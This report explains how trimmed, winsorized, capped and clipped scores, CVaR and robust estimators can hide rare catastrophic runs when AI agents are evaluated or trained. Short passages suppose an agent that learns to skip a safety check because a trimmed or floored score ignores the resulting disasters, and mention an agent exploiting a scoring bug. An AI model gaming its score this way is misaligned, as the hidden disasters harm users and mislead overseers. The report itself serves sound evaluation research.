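# Trimming, capping and smoothing outcomes when scoring AI agents, and the rare disasters this can hide

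## How many runs become one score

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as playing a video game, steering a simulated car, editing a code base or handling a refund. The same agent can get different results on the same task, because chance enters the environment and because most agents pick their actions partly at random. Researchers therefore let an agent attempt a task many times and reduce the outcomes to one number. If that number is a plain average, a few extreme outcomes, good or bad, can change it a lot. Statisticians have long dropped, replaced or limited extreme values to prevent this, and researchers now do the same when they evaluate and train agents. But a method that keeps rare luck from inflating a score can also remove rare disasters from it.

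A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. The agent collects rewards, which are numbers that the task's designer attaches to events (such as +1 for delivering a parcel and −100 for a crash). The return is the sum of these rewards, $R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. Many training methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up, but this doesn't affect what follows. For an agent built on a language model, the return is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The lower tail is the worst small fraction of an agent's possible returns, and the upper tail is the best small fraction. A disaster is a rare run whose loss is irreversible or far larger than ordinary gains and losses. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are frequent or large enough to dominate averages.

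An aggregate is any rule that turns many returns into one score. Researchers use aggregates to report results. For language-model agents they mostly report the average success rate, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because it counts a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. Developers can also use aggregates to compare agents and to judge the settings of a training algorithm, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on rewards, the aggregate is also the goal of training, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the agent to raise it. Training is risk-neutral if it maximises the plain average return, and risk-averse if it gives bad outcomes more weight than the plain average does.

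### Definitions

Take $n$ runs and sort their returns from worst to best, $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$. The mean is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{(i)} .$$

The mean gives each of the $n$ runs a weight of $1/n$, so the more extreme a run's return, the further it can move the mean. The median is the middle value of the sorted returns, or the average of the two middle values if the number of runs is even. The US standards institute NIST explains in its statistics handbook that extreme values distort the mean but not the median, because the median depends on ranks. A worst run that lost 20 million points has the same rank as one that lost 20.

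Trimmed and winsorized means lie between these two. Zhao and Poudyal (2023), in *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing*, a paper on insurance premiums, give both formulas with a separate fraction for each end, $p$ at the bottom and $q$ at the top. Writing $[x]$ for $x$ rounded down to a whole number, the trimmed mean drops the extremes and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-[np]-[nq]}\sum_{i=[np]+1}^{n-[nq]} R_{(i)} .$$

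The winsorized mean keeps all $n$ runs in the count but replaces each extreme return by the nearest one that survives:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left([np]\,R_{([np]+1)} + \sum_{i=[np]+1}^{n-[nq]} R_{(i)} + [nq]\,R_{(n-[nq])}\right).$$

In both cases, people usually set $p = q$. A "5% trimmed mean" then drops 5% of the runs at each end, 10% in all. *Alpha-Trimmed Mean*, a page by the statistics software company JMP, warns that some spreadsheet programs remove 5% in total instead. This difference can change the winner of a comparison, as the example below shows.

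The interquartile mean (IQM) is the trimmed mean with $p = q = 25\%$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it for benchmarks where researchers can do only a few runs, because it gives steadier estimates than the median and is less affected by outliers than the mean.

Other methods limit returns by value instead of by rank. A cap $c$ replaces $R$ by $\min(R, c)$, so any return above $c$ counts as $c$. A floor $f$ replaces $R$ by $\max(R, f)$, so any return below $f$ counts as $f$. Clipping applies both, and the score is the mean of the clipped returns. With a cap or a floor, the researcher chooses the threshold and the number of runs altered depends on the data, whereas with trimming and winsorizing the researcher chooses the number of runs and the threshold depends on the data. The optimality gap, which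 Agarwal and colleagues propose as an alternative to the mean, also uses a cap. It measures how far an agent falls short of a target score $\gamma$ and equals $\gamma$ minus the mean of $\min(R, \gamma)$, so lower is better.

Two further measures come from finance and concern only the lower tail. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that a run returns $z$ or less. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define the value at risk (VaR) and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of an agent's return as

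$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(R)\,dx .$$

VaR is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs from the rest. CVaR is the average return within that worst fraction. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001), titled after finance's other name for CVaR, estimates it from $n$ runs by sorting the returns and averaging the lowest $[n\alpha]$. The paper states both measures as losses, with the sign reversed, but this report uses returns, so a lower number is worse.

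### Three agents, a hundred runs each

Suppose a developer must choose between three agents and has run each 100 times. Agent A returned 10 every time. Agent B returned 5 in 97 runs and 400 in the other 3. Agent C returned 12 in 97 runs and −1,000 in the other 3.

| Aggregate | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 16.85 | −18.36 | B |
| Median | 10 | 5 | 12 | C |
| 5% trimmed mean | 10 | 5 | 12 | C |
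| 5% winsorized mean | 10 | 5 | 12 | C |
| Clipping to [−20, 20], then mean | 10 | 5.45 | 11.04 | C |
| Cap at 20 only, then mean | 10 | 5.45 | −18.36 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 5 | −595.2 | A |

The mean ranks B, the lucky agent, first. Three big wins contribute 1,200 of B's 1,685 points, and without them it would average 5, half of A's average. Symmetric methods (the median, the trimmed or winsorized mean, and clipping at both ends) reduce the effect of B's luck but rank C first. Trimming, for example, drops the five lowest and five highest returns, which removes C's three disasters and leaves only returns of 12. Only the one-sided methods rank A, the steady agent, first. The cap limits B's big wins but leaves C's losses at full size, while CVaR averages each agent's five worst runs, which for C are three at −1,000 and two at 12.

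A is not the best choice for every use. If the returns are money, the wins are real and the developer will run the agent thousands of times, B earns more, and capping its wins leaves real earnings out of its score. It is much harder to find a use for which C is best, since it loses money on average as well as in its worst runs.

The ranking also depends on numbers that the evaluator chooses. B overtakes A if the cap is above about 172. If the cap stays at 20, C overtakes A under any floor higher than about −55. With a floor of −100, C would score 8.64 and A would win. Trimming has a similar threshold in the number of runs removed. If a program treats "5%" as the total to remove and rounds down, it removes two runs from each end, which leaves one of C's disasters and one of B's wins in the data. The trimmed means are then 10 for A, 9.11 for B and 1.46 for C, so A comes first. Winsorizing two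 runs at each end changes nothing, because C's removed disasters are replaced with another −1,000 and B's removed wins with another 400, so B comes first with 16.85. A trimmed mean therefore hides disasters completely only when they are rarer than the trimming fraction, so the rarest disasters are the easiest to miss.

The problem here comes from treating both tails equally, which the formulas don't require. With $p = 0$ and $q = 5\%$, winsorizing changes only the highest outcomes and gives 10, 5 and −18.36, the same order as the cap.

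VaR is missing from the table because, despite its similar name, it behaves differently from CVaR. At 5%, it is 10 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C, so C again scores highest. C's disasters make up only 3% of its runs, so its fifth-worst return is an ordinary 12. At 2%, C's VaR drops to −1,000. Acerbi and Tasche criticize VaR more generally because it doesn't reflect how bad the losses beyond its threshold are.

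Their second complaint is that VaR is not sub-additive, meaning that it can rate two risks together as worse than the sum of the two apart, which a sound measure should never do. Suppose C performs two independent tasks, each with a 3% chance of returning −1,000 and otherwise a return of 12. Each task alone has a 5% VaR of 12, so the two sum to 24. But the chance of at least one disaster in the pair is 5.9%, just over the threshold, so the VaR of the combined return is −988. CVaR passes this test, because it is −595.2 for each task and about −1,006 for the two together, which is milder than the sum of −1,190. Zhao and Poudyal show that the winsorized mean is not sub-additive either.

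A common shortcut for computing CVaR is to average all returns at or below the VaR. This is exact for a continuous distribution, but it can be wrong when returns take only a few distinct values, as agents' returns often do. For C, the 5% VaR is 12 and all 100 runs return 12 or less, so the shortcut gives the plain mean, −18.36, instead of the correct −595.2.

### Steps, runs and tasks

The limits so far apply to the return of a whole run. Researchers also clip the reward of each step before adding the rewards up, which can give a very different score. If an agent earns 1 point in each of 30 steps and loses 1,000 in the next, its return is −970. Clipping the whole return to [−20, 20] gives −20, which is still bad, but clipping each step to [−1, 1] gives 30 − 1 = 29, which looks good. If an agent instead loses 1 point in each of 1,000 steps, step clipping leaves its return at −1,000, and whole-run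 clipping again gives −20. Step clipping therefore hides a large loss that comes all at once, while whole-run clipping hides the size of any loss beyond the floor, however it arose.

A training algorithm that learns from step-by-step rewards can still work with a cap on the whole run. Mead and colleagues do this by tracking the running total $R_t$ and giving the agent, at each step, the change in the capped total:

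$$r_t^{a} = \min(R_t, C) - \min(R_{t-1}, C) .$$

With a cap $C$ of 20 and rewards of 15, 10 and −8, the running totals are 15, 25 and 17, and the adjusted rewards are 15, 5 and −3. These sum to 17, the run's true return, because the run finished under the cap. The loss of 8 counts as only 3 because its first 5 points come out of the excess over the cap, which was never counted. Capping each step at 10 instead would have given 10 + 10 − 8 = 12. The cap is meant for training agents on CVaR. With the cap at the right level, an agent that maximises the capped mean provably also maximises CVaR.

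Most benchmarks contain many tasks, so scores have to be combined across tasks as well as runs. Agarwal and colleagues write $x_{m,n}$ for the score of run $n$ on task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each. They rescale the scores to make tasks comparable. On Atari video games, for example, a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The commonly used mean and median are calculated by averaging the runs within each task, then taking the mean or median of the $M$ task averages. Their IQM is instead a trimmed mean of all $M \times N$ runs pooled together.

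When every task has the same number of runs, the mean is the same whether we pool all runs or average within tasks first, but other summaries can change. Suppose C's 100 runs are split evenly over ten tasks, and its three disasters fall in three different tasks. The pooled IQM is 12. If we average within tasks first, three of the ten task averages are −89.2. Dropping the two lowest and two highest averages leaves one of those three, so the trimmed mean is −4.87. The median of the task averages is still 12, and would be even if a fourth task had a disaster. Agarwal and colleagues criticise the median because zero scores on nearly half the tasks do not change it.

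In Agarwal and colleagues' study of Atari games, a "run" is one complete training of an algorithm, and its score is the average return over 100 evaluation episodes. An interquartile mean (IQM) over these scores drops whole trained agents. A single catastrophic episode is averaged with 99 others before any trimming, and is dropped only if the agent's average falls in the top or bottom quarter of scores.

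Tests of language-model agents often score each run as 0 or 1. This amounts to clipping, because every failure counts as 0 no matter how much damage it did. If success means a return of at least 10, C succeeds in 97% of its runs and B in 3%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the average success rate and the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of its repeated runs. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest scores 50% on both measures. An agent with an even chance on every task also averages 50%, but over ten runs it solves only about one task in a thousand every time. The second measure shows how consistent an agent is, but it still doesn't show how much damage a failure does.

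One response is to report more than one number. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes. The safety score can still be high for an agent that causes disasters, because severity is capped at 1.0. If C's three disasters were its only violations, all of the highest grade, its safety score would be 0.97. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that test reports give the frequency and severity of errors without any composite score.

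### Errors and true extremes

Whether a −1,000 should count depends on what caused it. If the simulator crashed and wrote a default value, or the grading script opened the wrong file, the number reflects a fault in the test equipment. In that case C really is an agent that returns 12, and the trimmed mean is closer to the truth than the mean. But if the agent deleted a customer's records, the −1,000 is a real result, and an average that leaves it out misrepresents the agent. The returns are identical in both cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two, and someone has to check the logs of the three runs.

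In his lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance*, Vansteenberghe (2026) recommends routinely checking whether the extreme values in a new data set are genuine, errors, or artefacts of recording. He says capping genuine values "changes the population described". He also asks analysts to document every dropped row and every cap, with the evidence for it, so that a reader can disagree. Zhao and Poudyal make a similar objection to trimming in insurance, where the outlying claims may be legitimate observations.

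There is good evidence that the bad extremes among trained agents are often real. Patterson and colleagues tested DQN, a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and found rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, some of the trained agents flew off and accumulated negative reward until the episode hit its time limit. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. Patterson and colleagues argue that removing these agents means "simply ignoring" the algorithm's shortcomings. They note that researchers who study rats in mazes commonly exclude animals that perform very poorly. Those researchers have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but nobody has comparable grounds for excluding a trained agent.

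In some cases, the score is wrong but the behaviour is real. If an agent scores 400 by exploiting a bug in the scoring program, correcting the score does not change the fact that the agent exploited the bug.

A recorded extreme can also be a capped value that hides a more extreme outcome. Vansteenberghe gives an example from US census data, where 159 people have recorded capital gains of exactly 99,999 and the next highest value is 41,310. The data producer had capped the variable, and winsorizing the top 0.5% would only lower the cap to 34,095. Time limits can similarly cap how low an agent's score goes. In Mountain Car, an agent must rock a car with a weak engine up a hill and loses a point for every step. Early versions of the task had no time limit, and some agents needed a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. A later version stopped episodes at 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues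 ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made its average performance look better and its runs look more alike. An episode recorded at −200 under the shortest limit might have ended at −300 or −10,000 without it, and an evaluator can't tell which from the recorded return alone.

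## The statistical case for trimming and truncation

Suppose 100 runs each return 10, but a logging fault records one of the returns as 1,000,000. The mean rises to about 10,010. The median stays at 10, and so does any trimmed mean that drops at least one run from each end. In general, a fault can move the mean of $n$ runs by any amount $D$ by changing one recorded return by $nD$.

Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) defines it as the smallest share of arbitrary values that, when added to a sample of good ones, can move the estimate without limit. For a mean of $N$ values, one added value is enough, so the breakdown point is $1/(N+1)$, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) calls the worst possible value. The median's breakdown point is 1/2, the highest possible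 for any estimator that increases by $c$ when $c$ is added to every value. *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode* notes that trimmed means have breakdown points between 0 and 1/2, depending on how much they trim. The interquartile mean has a breakdown point of 1/4.

An estimate with a high breakdown point stays within bounds but can still be wrong. Klooster and Nielsen prove that when the bad values all lie on one side, the median does not converge to the centre of the good ones. Suppose the good returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and 10% of the recorded values are errors lying above all of them. The median of all the values is then roughly the 56th percentile of the good returns, which is 1.4 points too high, and more runs do not remove this error. Under their conditions, the Tukey estimator, which stops increasing its penalty for a value once the value is far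 enough away, does converge to the centre of the good values. That centre is the right answer only if the far-off values don't belong in the data.

### Heavy tails without errors

There is also a case for robust methods when every return is genuine. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate an agent's true mean return from $n$ runs and knows only that the returns have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) reviews error bounds for such estimates that hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the plain mean, the bound is $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$, which can hardly be improved without further assumptions.

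The median of means does better when $\delta$ is small. It splits the runs into $k$ blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Each average lands within twice its own standard deviation of the truth with probability at least 3/4. For the median to miss by more than that, at least half the blocks must miss, and the chance of this falls exponentially with $k$. With $k = 8\log(1/\delta)$ blocks, rounded up (logarithms here are natural), the error is at most

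$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

With 1,000 runs and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the bound is about 32σ for the plain mean and 0.66σ for the median of means. If a one-in-twenty chance of failure is acceptable, the plain mean has the better bound, 0.14σ against 0.31σ. The median of means is therefore most useful when an algorithm makes thousands of estimates and none of them can be far off.

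No estimator can do much better than this, and the proof in the survey relies on rare extremes. Suppose two agents nearly always return 0, but one occasionally returns $+c$ and the other, equally rarely, returns $-c$. If the extremes are rare enough, a sample of $n$ runs from either agent may well contain only zeros. When both samples do, any estimator gives the agents the same score, although one has a positive mean and the other a negative one.

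### Bandits with heavy tails

The best-known use of these estimators in sequential decisions is in *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012). In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of $K$ options, or arms, and each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution. The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not always playing the arm with the highest mean. A standard family of algorithms, upper confidence bound (UCB), estimates each arm's mean, adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often, and plays the arm with the highest total. This works only if the bonus reliably covers the estimate's error. For heavy-tailed rewards, the plain mean would need a much larger bonus, so Bubeck and colleagues replaced it with these estimators.

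They assume that $E|X|^{1+\kappa} \le u$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 and a known number $u$. With $\kappa = 1$ this means a finite variance, and smaller values allow heavier tails, including some with infinite variance. Their truncated mean of rewards $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is

$$\hat\mu_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\,\mathbf{1}\{|X_t| \le B_t\}, \qquad B_t = \left(\frac{ut}{\log(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\kappa)} .$$

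A reward larger in size than $B_t$ counts as 0, whereas ordinary clipping would count it as the threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate exceeds the true mean by no more than

$$4u^{1/(1+\kappa)}\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\kappa/(1+\kappa)},$$

and the same bound applies in the other direction. The median of means has a bound of the same form. For the plain mean, the bound grows with a power of $1/\delta$ instead of its logarithm, and the paper gives a distribution for which this is unavoidable.

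The resulting algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $n$. An arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best adds about $8(4u/\Delta)^{1/\kappa}\log n$ to the regret. With finite variance, this has the same order as the best possible regret for rewards between 0 and 1, even though the rewards can be heavy-tailed. With heavier tails, regret grows faster as $\Delta$ shrinks, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this.

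The truncated mean takes little computation to update, but it cuts rewards based on their distance from zero, so adding 100 to every reward can change which arms the agent plays. The median of means doesn't have this problem but takes more memory. It remains a standard tool, and the regret proofs in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) use it.

The lower bound uses arms whose entire mean reward comes from a rare event. In one instance, one arm gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% and another gives 10 with probability 0.5%. Both give 0 otherwise, so their means are 0.10 and 0.05. A 5% trimmed mean would converge to 0 for both arms and never separate them, while the estimators of Bubeck and colleagues eventually do.

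### Bias that vanishes and bias that stays

These estimators work because they discard less and less as the sample grows. With finite variance, the truncation threshold grows like $\sqrt{t}$, so it eventually exceeds any fixed loss. In the median of means, $\delta$ sets the number of blocks, so more data makes each block larger, and each includes its share of the extreme values. A trimmed mean can work the same way. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proves error bounds of the same logarithmic form for any distribution with finite variance, if the researcher drops about $\log(4/\delta)$ values from each end. For $\delta = 1\%$, that means dropping six values from each end, whether there are a hundred runs or a million.

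A fixed percentage behaves differently, as agent C from the earlier example shows. C returns 12 in 97% of runs and −1,000 in the rest, so its true mean is −18.36. The table assumes that exactly 3% of the runs are disasters, spread evenly, with $\delta = 1\%$ and $u$ set to C's actual mean squared return.

| Runs | Truncation with growing threshold | Six runs dropped at each end | 5% dropped at each end | Clipping to [−20, 20] |
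|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.64 | 12 | 12 | 11.04 |
| 1,000 | −13.80 | −12.58 | 12 | 11.04 |
| 10,000 | −17.90 | −17.79 | 12 | 11.04 |
| 100,000 | −18.31 | −18.30 | 12 | 11.04 |

With more runs, truncation with a growing threshold and trimming with a vanishing fraction both approach the true mean. A fixed 5% trim and a fixed clip estimate a different quantity, and more runs only make those estimates more precise. The theorems about the first two methods therefore do not justify using a fixed trim or clip when the aim is to know the mean.

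With 100 runs, however, all four methods hide C's disasters. The growing threshold passes 1,000 only at the 153rd run. By then C has had between four and five disasters on average, and the estimator has counted each as 0. The median of means can miss the disasters even with 370 runs. If the runs are split into 37 blocks of ten, about 74% of the blocks contain no disaster, so the median is almost always 12. That is off by about 30 points, which is within the error of about 109 points that the theorem allows for 370 runs at $\delta = 1\%$.

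In the bandit algorithm, $\delta$ also shrinks over the rounds, so an arm's threshold keeps growing only if the agent tries the arm often enough. For an arm it rarely tries, the bonus has to cover the remaining error. The theory also assumes that the agent can keep playing after any loss, and a disaster affects regret only through the arm's mean reward.

A fixed trim is still a sound choice in some settings. If the distribution is symmetric, the trimmed mean and the mean estimate the same number, and trimming can reduce noise without adding bias. Oliveira and colleagues point out that much of the older theory on choosing the trimming fraction from the data assumes this symmetry. They also cite a 1977 comparison on real data sets by the statistician Stephen Stigler, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the best estimators. A researcher may also want to know how an agent does in a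 typical run, but then the trimmed mean is the quantity being measured, not an estimate of the mean.

### Adaptive truncation in Mountain Car

Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extended the growing threshold to reinforcement learning. Their Heavy-DQN adds it to the neural-network algorithm DQN. Heavy-DQN keeps an approximate count $m$ of how often the agent has taken an action in similar situations, and sets a reward to 0 if its size exceeds $(Cm)^{1/(1+\kappa)}$, where $C$ is a constant tuned for the task.

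Heavy-DQN, which uses adaptive truncation, was tested on Mountain Car, where the agent normally loses 1 point per step. Each reward had symmetric noise added from an α-stable distribution with α = 1.1 and scale 5. This distribution has infinite variance, so the noise in a single reward could be far larger than the reward itself. The experiment compared Heavy-DQN with fixed clipping and with no clipping, using the same 24 random seeds for each. Only the truncation constant and the clipping range were tuned, and the best fixed range was [−5, 5]. Heavy-DQN quickly reached a near-optimal policy, while the other two got stuck in worse ones.

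With the best constant, 0.015, and the cautious choice of $\kappa = 0.05$, the threshold starts near 0.02 and reaches 5 only after about 360 visits. Adaptive truncation was therefore much stricter than the fixed clip at first and looser later. This may have helped for a reason unrelated to estimation. A truncated reward counts as 0, which is better than the usual −1, so truncation could make unfamiliar actions look attractive.

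The experiment supports truncation against noise, but it can't show what truncation does to real disasters. The noise was symmetric and unrelated to the agent's behaviour, so its extremes contained no useful information. Every step also had the same true penalty. Fixed clipping shrinks that penalty by the same amount everywhere, so its permanent bias could not have changed which policy was best. Zhuang and Sui's robust algorithms also beat the ordinary ones on two small synthetic tasks with 30 seeds each, but the noise there was symmetric too.

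### Learning from corrupted rewards

The theory asks more of an estimator when an adversary can tamper with the data. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, let an adversary see the whole sample and change up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it in any way. Their estimator splits $2N$ values into two halves. It sorts one half and reads off a low and a high cut-off, leaving a fraction

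$$8\varepsilon + \frac{12\log(4/\delta)}{N}$$

beyond each. It then clips the other half to these cut-offs and averages all of it. They call this a modified trimmed mean, although it replaces extreme values, as winsorizing does, and does not drop them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right) .$$

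Only the second term vanishes as the data grow, and no estimator can remove the first for all distributions with finite variance.

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) uses this estimator in Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. The paper assumes a simulator that supplies a new reward and next state for every state-action pair at every iteration. An adversary has all the information the learner has and can change the rewards in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the iterations so far.

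Ordinary Q-learning has no defence against an adversary who corrupts a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards. In the paper's counterexample, action L gives a reward of $d$, action R gives $-d$, and both lead to equally good futures. With $d = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, an adversary who replaces 1% of L's rewards with −299 and 1% of R's with +299 changes their averages to −2 and +2, so Q-learning wrongly prefers R. The adversary can make the error as large as it likes by using larger numbers.

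The robust version changes only how the learner handles rewards. At each iteration, for each state-action pair, it

1. adds the newly observed reward to the stored history for that pair;
2. applies the split-and-clip estimator to the whole history, which gives a filtered reward;
3. limits the filtered reward to a threshold $G_t$, in case the estimator fails or has too little data;
4. performs the usual Q-learning update with the filtered reward in place of the observed one.

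The threshold in step 3 starts at $2\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is a known bound on the size of the true rewards. Later it shrinks towards $\bar r$ plus an allowance for corruption. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/16, then after $T$ iterations, with high probability, the largest error in any learned value is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_0}{T} + \frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\bar r\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma},$$

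leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d_0$ is the initial error and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first two terms vanish with training and the third is permanent. Maity and Mitra conjecture that no algorithm can avoid it. The result also extends to unbounded, heavy-tailed rewards, if $\bar r$ is redefined as the larger of a bound on the mean rewards and a bound on their standard deviation. The learner must know these bounds and $\varepsilon$ in advance. The paper proves its guarantee but doesn't test the algorithm in experiments.

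### When the extremes are real

Now suppose that nobody has tampered with the rewards in the counterexample. Action L really does give a reward of 1 in 99% of tries and −299 in the other 1%, while R gives −1 in 99% of tries and 299 in the other 1%. The true means are −2 for L and +2 for R. The learner sees the same kind of data as before, and ordinary Q-learning now correctly chooses R. The robust algorithm, set for 1% corruption, still estimates the rewards as 1 and −1, so it chooses L, the action with the rare disaster.

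The guarantee still holds in this case. L's rewards have a standard deviation of about 30, so $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 3, which is also the gap between the estimate of 1 and the true mean of −2. The error allowance that protects the learner from an adversary is therefore large enough to include the disaster's entire effect on the mean.

No better estimator could fix this. Lugosi and Mendelson prove their lower bound with an adversary who lowers the largest values to a cut-off. The altered sample is indistinguishable from an uncorrupted sample drawn from a distribution with a shorter tail, so no procedure can determine which mean is correct. They note that the adversary can raise the smallest values in the same way. The data for action L are compatible with both a mean of 1 and a mean of −2, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 1.5 in one of the two cases. A robust estimator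 assumes that the extreme values are corrupted, without anyone checking the logs.

The estimator determines how rare a disaster must be to disappear from the score. Oliveira and colleagues also treat corrupted samples, and their trimmed mean drops a fraction $\varepsilon$ plus a few more values from each end. With enough runs, it removes all disasters if their probability is below $\varepsilon$ and only some if it is higher. The split-and-clip estimator clips a larger share of values because of the factor of 8 in its formula. When set for 1% corruption, it clips more than 8% at each end regardless of the number of runs, so it would always hide C's disasters, which have a probability of 3%.

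Lugosi and Mendelson point out that $\varepsilon$, the corruption level, need not be exact. An upper bound is enough, and the guarantee then holds at that bound. A generous bound is the cautious choice against tampering, but it is reckless when the extreme returns are real disasters, because a developer who enters 5% to be safe clips more than 40% of the returns at each end and is left with something close to the median.

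## What happens when a score that ignores a tail is maximised

Agents A, B and C behaved the same way however their developer scored them. In practice, developers train agents to raise a score, or try many versions and keep the one that scores highest. The choice of scoring method then affects how the agent behaves, including how often it causes disasters and how bad they are. If a loss doesn't lower the score, this process doesn't discourage it.

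### Trimming and the size of a disaster

Let $Q(u)$ be the return that separates the worst fraction $u$ of runs from the rest, which is the VaR at level $u$. The plain mean is the average of $Q(u)$ over all $u$ from 0 to 1. With unlimited runs, the mean after trimming a fraction $\beta$ from each end averages only the middle:

$$T_\beta = \frac{1}{1-2\beta}\int_\beta^{1-\beta} Q(u)\,du .$$

Now let an agent have a disaster with probability $p$. The disaster returns $-L$, which is below every ordinary return. If $G(v)$ is the quantile function of the ordinary returns alone, then

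$$Q(u) = \begin{cases} -L & \text{if } u \le p,\\[2pt] G\!\left(\dfrac{u-p}{1-p}\right) & \text{if } u > p. \end{cases}$$

When $p$ is smaller than $\beta$, the integral starts above $p$ and only the second line matters:

$$T_\beta = \frac{1}{1-2\beta}\int_\beta^{1-\beta} G\!\left(\frac{u-p}{1-p}\right)du .$$

This expression doesn't contain $L$, so the score is the same whether a disaster loses a hundred points or a hundred million. The probability $p$ still affects the score, but only because each disaster that trimming drops takes the place of a bad ordinary run, which then stays in the average.

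This effect is usually small. If the ordinary returns are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the 5% trimmed mean is 10 without disasters and 9.69 when 3% of runs are disasters. Suppose the agent learns to skip a safety check, which adds 1 point to every ordinary run but causes a loss of 1,000 in 3% of runs. Its trimmed mean rises from 10 to 10.69, while its true mean falls from 10 to −19.33.

Once $p$ exceeds $\beta$, the disasters beyond that fraction count in full. At $p = 6\%$, one percentage point of disasters remains after trimming and lowers the trimmed mean by about 11 points. Maximising the trimmed mean therefore favours keeping $p$ below $\beta$, but gives almost no reason to reduce it further. An agent can raise its score by accepting disasters in up to a fraction $\beta$ of runs if this improves its ordinary runs. The same limit applies to the winsorized mean, because it also depends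 only on $Q(u)$ between $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. For the median, the limit is almost half of all runs.

The allowance is less exact when the number of runs is limited. If an evaluator does 100 runs and drops the five best and five worst, an agent with a 3% disaster rate has more than five disasters in about 8% of evaluations, and the size of the loss then affects the score. On average this lowers the example agent's score by about 1.4 points, while its disasters lower the true mean by 30 points.

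Maximising a trimmed mean need not produce disasters. If the safest behaviour also gives the best ordinary runs, it will have the highest trimmed mean too. The problem arises when safer behaviour lowers the score in ordinary runs, as in the example, where the check lowered it by 1 point.

### Floors and the price of a disaster

A floor works differently, because every disaster counts but none counts for more than a fixed amount. With a floor at $-c$, ordinary returns that stay above it and average $\mu$, and disasters that lose more than $c$, the score is

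$$E[\max(R,-c)] = (1-p)\,\mu - p\,c .$$

A floor on the score makes the total penalty for disasters proportional to their frequency, whatever their size. With a floor at −20, skipping the safety check still raises the score from 10 to 10.07. Any shortcut with a 3% risk of disaster would raise the score if it added more than 0.93 points to ordinary runs. If the disaster were scored at its true value of −1,000, the shortcut would have to add more than 31 points.

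A floor also removes an agent's reason to limit further damage once its return has fallen that low. With a floor of −20, an agent that has already lost 20 points can't lower its score further. A gamble with a 1% chance of bringing its return back to 10, and a 99% chance of ending at −1,000, raises its expected score from −20 to −19.7.

### A rare event over many runs

If each run has an independent 3% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.97^n$. This passes one half at 23 runs and reaches 95% at 100 runs. So a customer who runs the agent 100 times is very likely to see a disaster of the kind that a 5% trim removes from the score. If the risk is one in a thousand per run, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 95% after about 3,000 runs.

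Trimming totals over many runs, instead of single runs, would reveal the problem. Agent C's median return on a single run is 12, but its median total over a hundred runs is −1,836, far below the 1,200 obtained by multiplying 12 by 100. The total is negative because the median set of a hundred runs contains three disasters at −1,000 each.

This calculation assumes that the disasters are independent. If one software fault causes all of them, they may occur together. In the extreme case, there is a 97% chance that none of 100 runs ends in disaster and a 3% chance that all of them do. The expected number of disasters is still three, but trimming the totals would again hide the risk of 100 disasters.

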